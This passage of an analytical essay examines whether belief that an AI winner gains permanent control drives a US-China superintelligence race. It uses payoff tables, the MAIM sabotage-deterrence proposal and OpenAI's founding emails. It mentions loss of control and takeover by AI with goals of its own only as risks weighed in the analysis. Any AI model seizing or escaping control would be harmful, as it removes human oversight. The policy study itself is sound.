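The third danger is that the few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner argues that the government should take charge, because a company's chief executive could use superintelligence to stage a coup. He notes that the American military could already seize power, and that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long prevented it. But these protections would be weaker against a plotter with robot soldiers. Katzke and Futerman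 add that a race would force the government to build the system quickly and secretly, without public input.

Rendall and colleagues include the simpler risk that the United States might lose. They also describe how a race could cause a war that neither side planned. Governments short of time might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated retaliation. Because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

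How strongly these dangers count against racing depends on their size. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would build. But the example leaves out the other two dangers. If building also brings a 10% risk of war, and then a 10% risk of dictatorship at home, the total risk is 27% and the state should hold back.

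Katzke and Futerman think any non-negligible risk would make both states prefer that nobody builds the AI. That is true of a state that wants only to be left alone. A state that also hopes to cure diseases or spread its values would accept some risk, and many people who believe in lock-in have such hopes.

### Four payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by starting with the payoffs as a racer sees them and changing one number at a time. The exact numbers are arbitrary, so they ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs.

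| Assumption added at each step | Neither races | Actor races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than racers think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is less likely to bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The racer sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. It remains one when a mutual race becomes more dangerous, because if the rival races, the payoff is still 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. So telling racers that races are dangerous isn't enough to persuade them to hold back.

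When winning becomes less valuable, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant choice. That is strictly right, but a cautious government would still race, because racing is never worse than holding back and is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

Only the final change makes the game a trust dilemma, in which holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 33% likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the change by arguing that cooperation could make AI safer and reduce hostility. A reader who doubts this has no reason to stop treating the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

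There may be a shorter argument for the same result. The tables include danger only when both sides race, but a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. If that lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 in the second row, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to hold back. The disagreement with racers is therefore largely about how dangerous it is to build superintelligence without a competitor close behind.

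Belief in lock-in makes restraint harder to justify. Suppose an actor values permanent defeat at −5 instead of 0 in the last row. If each side has an even chance of losing a mutual race, the payoff from a mutual race also falls, from 1 to −1.5. To justify restraint, the actor now has to be 64% confident that its rival will hold back too, up from 33%.

### Making the rival race

These calculations treat the rival's choice as fixed, but a rival may race because it sees the other side racing, a point Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider crucial. Racing gives the rival reason to fear defeat and may convince it that mutual restraint is hopeless. A state that holds back can still try to influence its rival through agreements or threats.

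Restraint can be worthwhile even with the racer's own payoffs if the actor's choice influences the rival's. Suppose a rival would hold back 80% of the time if the actor did, but only 10% of the time if the actor raced. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average and racing 2.2. If the actor's choice had no influence on the rival's, racing would always be better.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the influence is small. He expects AI progress itself to alert China to the importance of AGI, as AI automates programming and investors spend trillions, whatever American officials say about a race. If so, American restraint would make little difference unless it also slowed that progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think the two countries were in a race to AGI in 2025, and Rendall and colleagues still doubted in October 2026 that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. If they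 are right, American restraint could still influence whether China joins a race.

### Why a state might attack first

Two states can both prefer a deal to a war and still fight, because one of them can't be trusted to keep the deal once it grows stronger. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. It is especially severe if the leader in AI is about to become so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking the deal.

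Suppose a state that is behind in the race values independence at 100 and subjection at 0. The leader promises it terms worth 80. If the state attacks the leader's data centres instead, it expects a payoff of 40, allowing for failure and retaliation.

| What the state expects if it is betrayed | Payoff if the leader keeps its promise | Payoff if the leader breaks it | When attacking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
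| Defeat, with a good chance of recovering later | 80 | 50 | Never |
| Permanent subjection | 80 | 0 | If it trusts the promise less than 50% |

The leader can't easily solve this by being generous. Even if it promises full independence, worth 100, the state will still attack when its trust in the leader is below 40%.

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal has this weakness, because the United States would make its offer when it was clearly about to win, which is when China would have the least power to enforce the terms. He cites the US offer to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. But the Soviet Union and China already had bombs when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the United States was not asking its main rivals to trust it while they were defenceless. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities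 for AGI* rates a race between the two countries as far worse than a deal, in part because it is unclear how anyone would get out of the race.

Even so, an attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be an extraordinary risk to run in response to a seemingly harmless activity. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also mention Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and where a war could break out anyway.

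The early nuclear age is mildly reassuring, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, once favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build one. Still, the United States had less to lose by waiting than a believer in lock-in would, because a Soviet bomb did not threaten to end American independence for good.

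### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent a race by using this impulse to attack. They call their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. A state that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks.

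Critics doubt that states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says deterrence would also need some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent superintelligence. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

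Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it forever. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let states build it without giant data centres that rivals could target. AI might also make projects so secure that only missiles could stop them, and a state with bad intelligence might hit the wrong data centre. Deterrence also works only if every state understands the threat beforehand.

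Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states would threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a race might be just as likely as deterrence to end in nuclear war, and that a delay would allow more time for safety research and diplomacy.

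Racers can take some comfort from these criticisms, because rivals are less likely to attack an American project if they can't see or stop it. But the same secrecy would let a rival's project advance unseen, and a frightened government might attack on suspicion alone.

### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky's distinction between "competition" and "caution" helps explain why people who accept the same facts give such different advice. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he ranks four outcomes. The worst is a takeover by AI with goals of its own. The next worst is a scramble in which countries with extremely advanced technology try to outgrow or fight each other, perhaps leaving one person in permanent control of much of the galaxy. Negotiated rules would be better, and a long period of reflection before anyone did anything irreversible would be best.

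One purpose of caution is therefore to prevent lock-in. Karnofsky worries that countries that suspect each other of planning lock-in will attack early, and that the resulting conflict could put the wrong people in power.

He expects people to give competition too much weight, partly because it is exciting and pays well. They are also too confident that they know who the villains are, and they find a hostile country easier to fear than a badly designed machine because the machine sounds like something from a film.

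Karnofsky offers no data for these guesses about psychology. They don't show that racers are wrong, since China could be dangerous even if people enjoy competing with it. But a racer who finds the case for racing obvious should ask how much of its appeal comes from the argument itself. Karnofsky accepts that someone who cares mostly about caution might want to hurry now, so that one country has enough of a lead to slow down later.

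He thinks the choice depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI do what its developers intend. An informal survey was sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some gave less than a 5% chance that AI failing to do what its developers intend would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others gave more than 95%. Two people equally convinced of lock-in could therefore reach opposite conclusions about racing without either making a logical error.

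### What racers say about agreements

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty is that cheating would bring too large an advantage. He compares such a treaty with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had agreed to have none, a country that secretly built a few dozen could have threatened everyone. An agreement not to build superintelligence resembles total nuclear disarmament if a few months of secret work would be decisive.

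Katzke and Futerman reply that imperfect inspections would be enough in a trust dilemma, as long as they made each side confident enough that the other wasn't cheating. They also argue that superintelligence would be easier to limit by agreement than most weapons. Political scientists have found that states often reject arms control because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. An agreement is easier when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions, since it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody relies on it yet.

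The second condition is more convincing than the first. Companies already build huge data centres to sell ordinary AI services, and a satellite photograph can't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to train a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Their argument therefore favours reaching an agreement early, and would weaken as the technology improved.

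### If the rival is certain to race

Racers can also argue that it is too late for restraint because the rival has already decided to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the state does. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but a government with good evidence of a large secret programme might come close to it.

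In that case, most of the danger exists whatever the government does, and it has a strong reason to race unless holding back would lower the total risk. But it could also help its rival avoid a disaster. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. A state could do this while racing, though some safety methods might also help the rival build more useful systems.

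### Spending a lead on safety

The case for racing now to be careful later depends on where the lead comes from. Suppose AI would normally take four years to reach a dangerous level. A state that works twice as fast gets there in two years, with only two years of safety research done. If its rival hasn't sped up, the state can stop for two years and finish with the same four years of safety research. The only gain is that it can do half of the research with much better models. If the rival has also doubled its speed, neither state has a lead that would let it stop, and both have lost two years of safety research.

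A state can also gain a lead by protecting its secrets, which takes no time away from safety work. Aschenbrenner considers this urgent, writing in 2024 that China could easily steal from American laboratories and so would soon have any breakthrough made there. By his own reasoning, a country that races without first securing its laboratories speeds up its rival as well as itself.

The leader would also have to stop at the right time. Aschenbrenner notes that Western companies would need to coordinate before any of them could risk slowing down, which is one of his reasons for wanting a government project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would use its lead to slow down, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for danger, which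 are of little use to a developer who can't stop when a system fails one. A plan to use a lead for safety is therefore much more credible if the developer has decided in advance which results would make it stop.

### When racing pays

The table gives three made-up cases for a state that sincerely believes in lock-in. The state values its own victory at 100, a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 80, a rival's permanent rule at 20, and war or loss of control at 0. A rival that races alone wins unless it loses control, and the risk of losing control is the same whoever builds superintelligence.

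| The state's position | Risk that racing causes a war | Risk of losing control | Chance of winning otherwise | Value of racing | Racing is better if the chance that the rival races anyway is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well ahead, secure and hard to attack | 5% | 10% | 80% | 72 | Above 13% |
| Slightly ahead | 20% | 20% | 60% | 44 | Above 57% |
| Far behind and likely to provoke an attack | 50% | 30% | 20% | 13 | Never |

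A state in the strongest position should race even if it mostly trusts its rival. A state far behind has the strongest reason to seek an agreement, but it shouldn't race even if it is certain that its rival will. For a state slightly ahead, whether to race depends mainly on whether its rival would respond to restraint.

Permanence matters most to the state that is slightly ahead. If that state expected a rival's rule to be temporary and valued that outcome at 60, it would race only if it thought the rival was at least 82% likely to race anyway. A risk of dictatorship at home would also make the state less willing to race. If that risk lowered the value of its own victory from 100 to 76, the threshold would rise from 57% to 71%.

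Someone who wants to race for the good of the world has to count the harm that a war or an uncontrolled AI would do to other countries as well as their own. They also need good reason to think that their own side would leave people free to change course after winning.

The table also treats racing as a single decision, but a state that holds back can start racing later if it sees its rival do so. Waiting is a good plan if the state would notice within a month or two and could still catch up. If a two-month delay would leave it too far behind to catch up, the state has to decide before it knows what its rival is doing, and the case for racing is much stronger.

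## Has the belief moved companies and governments?

Fear that one person or company would control advanced AI, and through it the future, helped create OpenAI and led it to break with its main funder two years later. The evidence that belief in lock-in has moved governments is much weaker. American officials often say they are racing China, but they could say the same because of trade, prestige or ordinary military rivalry.

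Belief in lock-in explains an action well if the people who took it had said that the winner would gain lasting control, if they would not otherwise have taken it, and if no simpler motive explains it equally well. Few cases meet all three conditions.

### Keeping AGI away from Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory working towards AGI, the year before. Altman's message is in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong collection of emails released during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In June, Altman proposed creating the first general AI under a foundation. Five people, including Altman, Musk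 and Bill Gates, would decide what to do when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world.

OpenAI launched that December. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, when a New York Times journalist asked for a comment, he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. Musk didn't say how long such control would last, but his worry is close to a belief in lock-in. The second remark was meant for the press, but the first was private, and he made both years before any lawsuit, so he wasn't writing to help a legal case.

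Musk also wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. In the same email in which he worried about DeepMind ruling the world, he told Greg Brockman, another founder, to offer recruits higher pay. He might have done so even without that worry, since Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's staff, and Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year.

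Musk has also given other reasons for founding OpenAI. At the 2026 trial, he traced it to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). By other accounts, Page was content to let people and digital minds compete and the best win. Musk also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, with "no counterbalance" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If he mainly feared that Page would let machines replace people, he was worried about a disaster under Google rather than about Google's rule. In the race models, that fear would count as a rival's win being less safe, not as greater enmity.

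One commenter on the email collection suspects that people like Musk want to do the most important thing in the world themselves, and that he would have found another reason to start a laboratory. Another thinks OpenAI would not have launched without Musk's support, which he gave because he feared a Google AGI under Page. Fear of Google's control probably helped create OpenAI, but ambition and fear of careless development might have been enough on their own.

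### The quarrel over control in 2017

By early 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote in July that with enough money they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He wanted to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI (2024) published this email and others in response to Musk's lawsuit. They are original messages, but OpenAI chose them to support its side.

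Nine days after Sutskever's email, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed turning the non-profit into a company in 2018 and eventually into a government project. Brockman's notes from the previous week show that he, Sutskever and Musk already doubted that a non-profit was still the right structure. They needed capital, and fear of China was one more reason for a change they were already considering.

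Fear of lasting control had a clearer effect in September. Musk wanted to be chief executive of the new company, with most of the shares and initial control. He said his control would quickly shrink as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, which he thought suitable if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. Then they wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, so it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

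This is the best evidence that the belief has changed anyone's conduct. Two founders raised the danger in private and turned down an offer they wanted, at the risk of losing their main source of money. But in the same email they admitted that they hadn't seriously considered what success would mean for the world, because it seemed "so hubristic". They hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier because they hoped for a financial return within two or three years. So although the fear had existed since OpenAI's founding, it had mattered less to them than money for weeks of negotiation.

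The founders may also simply not have wanted Musk as a boss. Altman testified in 2026 that they thought no single person should control AGI and that Musk was a poor fit for the company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The claims were about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so we can't tell from the verdict which motive was stronger.

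Fear of a dictatorship didn't make the founders willing to do anything to win. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should make clear it would rather be "red than dead". In the race models' terms, he put enmity below 1. He took the danger seriously enough to raise it with his main funder, but in the same email he planned to expand as fast as he could, with custom chips, a huge data centre and growth from about 40 employees at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

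Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A group of former OpenAI executives founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021, and Musk started another, xAI, in 2023. Several people who distrusted whoever was ahead in AI thus responded by starting their own laboratories. In most of the race models, each additional competitor makes the race more dangerous for everyone.

### Anthropic's two reasons for staying ahead

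Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different reason for founding his company. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the plan was to build AI carefully and so lead other companies to copy the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice.

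Amodei's account does not depend on lock-in, but it requires Anthropic to be near the front, because a leading company has more influence. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads others to run both races too. Amodei's account is weaker evidence of motive than the OpenAI founders' private emails, because he wrote it nearly six years after Anthropic's founding, while asking for legislation.

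Amodei comes closer to a belief in lock-in when he writes about states. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it to win over other countries. He was counting on even a temporary lead to produce a lasting result, which he called an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 2026 he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments. The EA Forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes his warning of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that could watch everything anyone did.

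In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, recalls this warning in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) and thinks Amodei later became a staunch supporter of winning the race.

Anthropic has acted on this view by lobbying for strict controls on chip exports to China. The controls would also protect it from cheaper competitors. In May 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said that the Chinese company DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had unlimited computing power. Fear of dictatorship and commercial interest are both reasons to support the controls, so one can't tell from the lobbying which matters more to the company.

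In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh them, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. Amodei can hold his belief sincerely even if Bauschard is right.

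### Would they slow down if others did?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to make. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin* as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

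These are the preferences of players in a trust dilemma. They don't show why each man fears a faster rival, since a firm worried only about losing customers would answer the same way. Both men also risked nothing by giving these answers, because neither expected his rivals to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, argued in a 2025 interview that most of the people racing would want to go fast even if they could agree with their rivals to slow down, so the race is not mainly a coordination failure. If he is right, the developers' own enthusiasm explains more of the speed than fear of a rival's permanent victory does.

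Some of what developers write supports Karnofsky. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry no matter who wins the race. But Amodei published the essay, in September, to call for slower progress. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. This counts somewhat against Karnofsky, though it is easier to support a slowdown that would also bind one's competitors.

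### A six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026) reported the announcement the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was six weeks or more, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

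Here a developer gave up some speed without waiting for anyone else, despite fearing that an authoritarian state will win. In the same essay, Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: AI will bring great benefits, he thinks it can be built safely, and "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The fear of an authoritarian winner therefore limits how far he will slow down.

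He says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of the lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Anthropic therefore risked its own position in the American market more than its country's position against China. The patriot in the earlier example, who fears a foreign victory but doesn't much mind which American company wins, would do the same. Better protection against theft also helps preserve the lead over China.

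Anthropic may also have delayed for commercial reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out in September that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A wish to look responsible before selling shares explains the delay better than a wish to protect its lead. A slowdown that binds everyone suits the leading company, but Anthropic delayed on its own, which gives competitors time to catch up.

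Others objected that any slowdown helps China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had just written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### What the American government has said and done

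In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation treats AGI like the first atomic bomb, as something to acquire before a rival does. No other American government document comes as close to the reasoning behind lock-in. But the commission can't spend money or set policy, and two years later private companies still build the leading American models.

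The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by arguing that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won without gaining control over the Soviet Union. A government can want this kind of dominance for its companies and military without expecting the winner to control the long-run future.

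Trump's September 2026 post sounds like it expresses a belief in a winner-take-all contest. Rendall and colleagues also quote him as insisting that the United States is leading China and everyone else and "will continue to do so". But he didn't say what the winner would get, or for how long. He was responding to calls for a slowdown, and a slogan about winning is a useful reply to them whatever he believes about superintelligence.

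Triolo makes the strongest causal claim, that American officials are guided by a belief that the country whose company first reaches AGI will have a decisive strategic advantage. He traces the chip export controls of October 2022 partly to writers on AI safety, and to officials who came from a Washington research centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. These connections are real, but they don't show what persuaded the officials. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, listed computing alongside other strategic technologies when he explained his thinking that autumn. A government worried only about missiles and code-breaking might have restricted the same chips.

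It helps to ask which American actions would make sense only if officials believed in lock-in.

| Action | Would a government that feared lock-in do it? | Would a government that wanted only wealth and military strength do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip exports to China (2022) | Yes | Yes |
| Remove rules that slow American developers (2025) | Probably | Yes |
| Allow some sales of powerful H200 chips to China | Probably not | Yes, for the revenue |
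| Ask companies for voluntary audits (2026) | Possibly | Possibly |
| Set up a hotline with China for AI incidents (2026) | Possibly | Possibly |

All of these actions can be explained without a belief in lock-in, and the chip sales suggest that officials don't hold it. Rendall and colleagues also take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Officials could reply that the sales protect the American lead by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. But selling the chips would still be a strange risk for officials who expected China to rule the world if it finished first.

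The audits are part of the White House Accord of September 2026, which Gan expects will not change the pace of the race. The hotline came out of a Chinese state visit in the same month, and Amodei praised it in his November essay. A government that believed coming second meant permanent defeat might still want a hotline, because neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI.

### Is China racing?

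Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Triolo says the companies building China's most advanced models have little or no connection to the army and concentrate on civilian uses. He thinks officials in Beijing know about the American idea of a decisive advantage but probably haven't worked out what it implies.

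China's published plans are mostly about spreading the use of AI throughout the economy. The 2017 plan that alarmed Musk aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, with uses in farming and manufacturing as well as security and surveillance. In August 2025 the government's "AI Plus" policy set adoption targets for AI agents and devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected the first superintelligence to determine the long-run future would care less about how widely industry used today's models.

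Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The chief executive of the technology company Alibaba had just called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the goal. But that statement describes a company's ambitions, not government policy.

China's emphasis on diffusion could also reflect a shortage of chips. A country that can't buy enough of the best chips to lead in training models may sensibly concentrate on using models, even if its leaders would rather race. In that case, China's conduct might change quickly if it had more chips. A secret programme would also leave few public traces, although a very large one would be hard to hide. The available evidence makes it unlikely that a belief in lock-in drives Chinese policy today, but it is a much poorer guide to what China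 would do if an American company seemed close to superintelligence.

### Talk of a race as a cause of one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such talk could make governments see AI as a contest with one winner, discourage cooperation on safety, and persuade rivals that they had to join in.

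This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the technology. In the trust dilemma described at the beginning, when racing alone is worth 9, a state holds back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. Suppose a Chinese official is 60% confident that the United States will hold back, and a series of American speeches about winning then lowers that confidence to 40%. The official should now favour racing, even if the speakers meant only to please voters.

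In later work Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some of these people believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they speak to and gain from lighter regulation and government support. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". OpenAI wrote in its 2024 post about a private lawsuit involving Musk that America must remain the global leader in AI.

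An argument that benefits the person making it can still be true. Amodei's warnings about China support export controls that help his company, but he also warns that AI companies are dangerous, which doesn't help it. One way to judge speakers' sincerity is to look for sacrifices they accept. By that standard, Sutskever and Brockman's refusal of Musk's terms in 2017 is good evidence of sincerity, while a call for less regulation of one's own industry is very little evidence of it.

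The missile gap is a precedent for a race based on a mistake. In the late 1950s, the United States raced to catch up with the Soviet Union in long-range missiles when it was in fact ahead. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the other services. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that it didn't exist, and satellite photographs confirmed this later in 1961.

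Learning the truth did not stop the build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles on land, and around the end of the decade the Soviet Union overtook it. By then each side could justify building more by pointing to the other's real missiles. The two countries were bitter rivals with nuclear weapons and would probably have built many missiles anyway, so the mistake can explain only part of the race. The comparison is also imperfect because Americans feared a surprise attack rather than permanent foreign rule. Still, the episode makes it plausible that exaggerated claims about China could lead to a race that continues after officials stop believing them.

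### How strong is the causal evidence?

People who say that AI will decide who rules the world don't always act as if they believe it. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world, but Russia has not since produced a model close to the frontier. It had less money and fewer chips than the United States or China, but a government that took the statement literally would have made a much greater effort.

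The record is also uneven. Historians can read about the fears of OpenAI's founders in their private emails only because the founders later fought in court. No comparable set of emails is available from Google's leaders, the White House or the Chinese government. The belief may have influenced them more than the record shows, or OpenAI's founders may have been unusually influenced by it. A commenter on the email collection says that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him by the end of 2015, which is unlikely to be true of most politicians.

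Timing gives a better idea of the size of the effect. OpenAI's founders feared an AGI dictatorship when the company had 55 employees and 600 specialised chips. That fear was enough reason for them to start a laboratory and to decide who should run it, but a race on today's scale needed outside money. The largest sums came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed how many people wanted to use such a system. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion. The investors who funded this growth expected a return, which didn't require believing that anyone would control the future.

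## What would lower the perceived stakes of winning?

In the earlier worked example, an actor values its own victory at 100 and disaster at 0, and stops wanting to race once it values a rival's victory at more than about 52. A measure could therefore reduce the incentive to race without making AI any safer, as long as it convinced each side that losing would still leave them with more than that.

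### Giving the profits away

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a pledge to donate much of any extreme profits from AI. They wanted to spread the benefits of AI and avoid locking in harmful values. In Bova and colleagues' version of Armstrong's model, the clause also makes developers more careful.

Let τ be the share of the profits that every firm pledges. Let δ be how much a firm dislikes the donations, on a scale where keeping the money is 0 and disaster is 1. A safe win is then worth 1 − τδ instead of 1, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Dividing the gap by the value of winning gives the new enmity:

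e′ = (1 − τ)e / (1 − τδ)

When two firms know each other's capabilities and μ = 2, their risk of disaster is e′/2 − e′²/12. The table assumes that they mind the donations only a little (δ = 0.2).

| Share of profits pledged | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 | Average payoff, e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Average payoff, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 42% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.67 | 25% | 0.49 |
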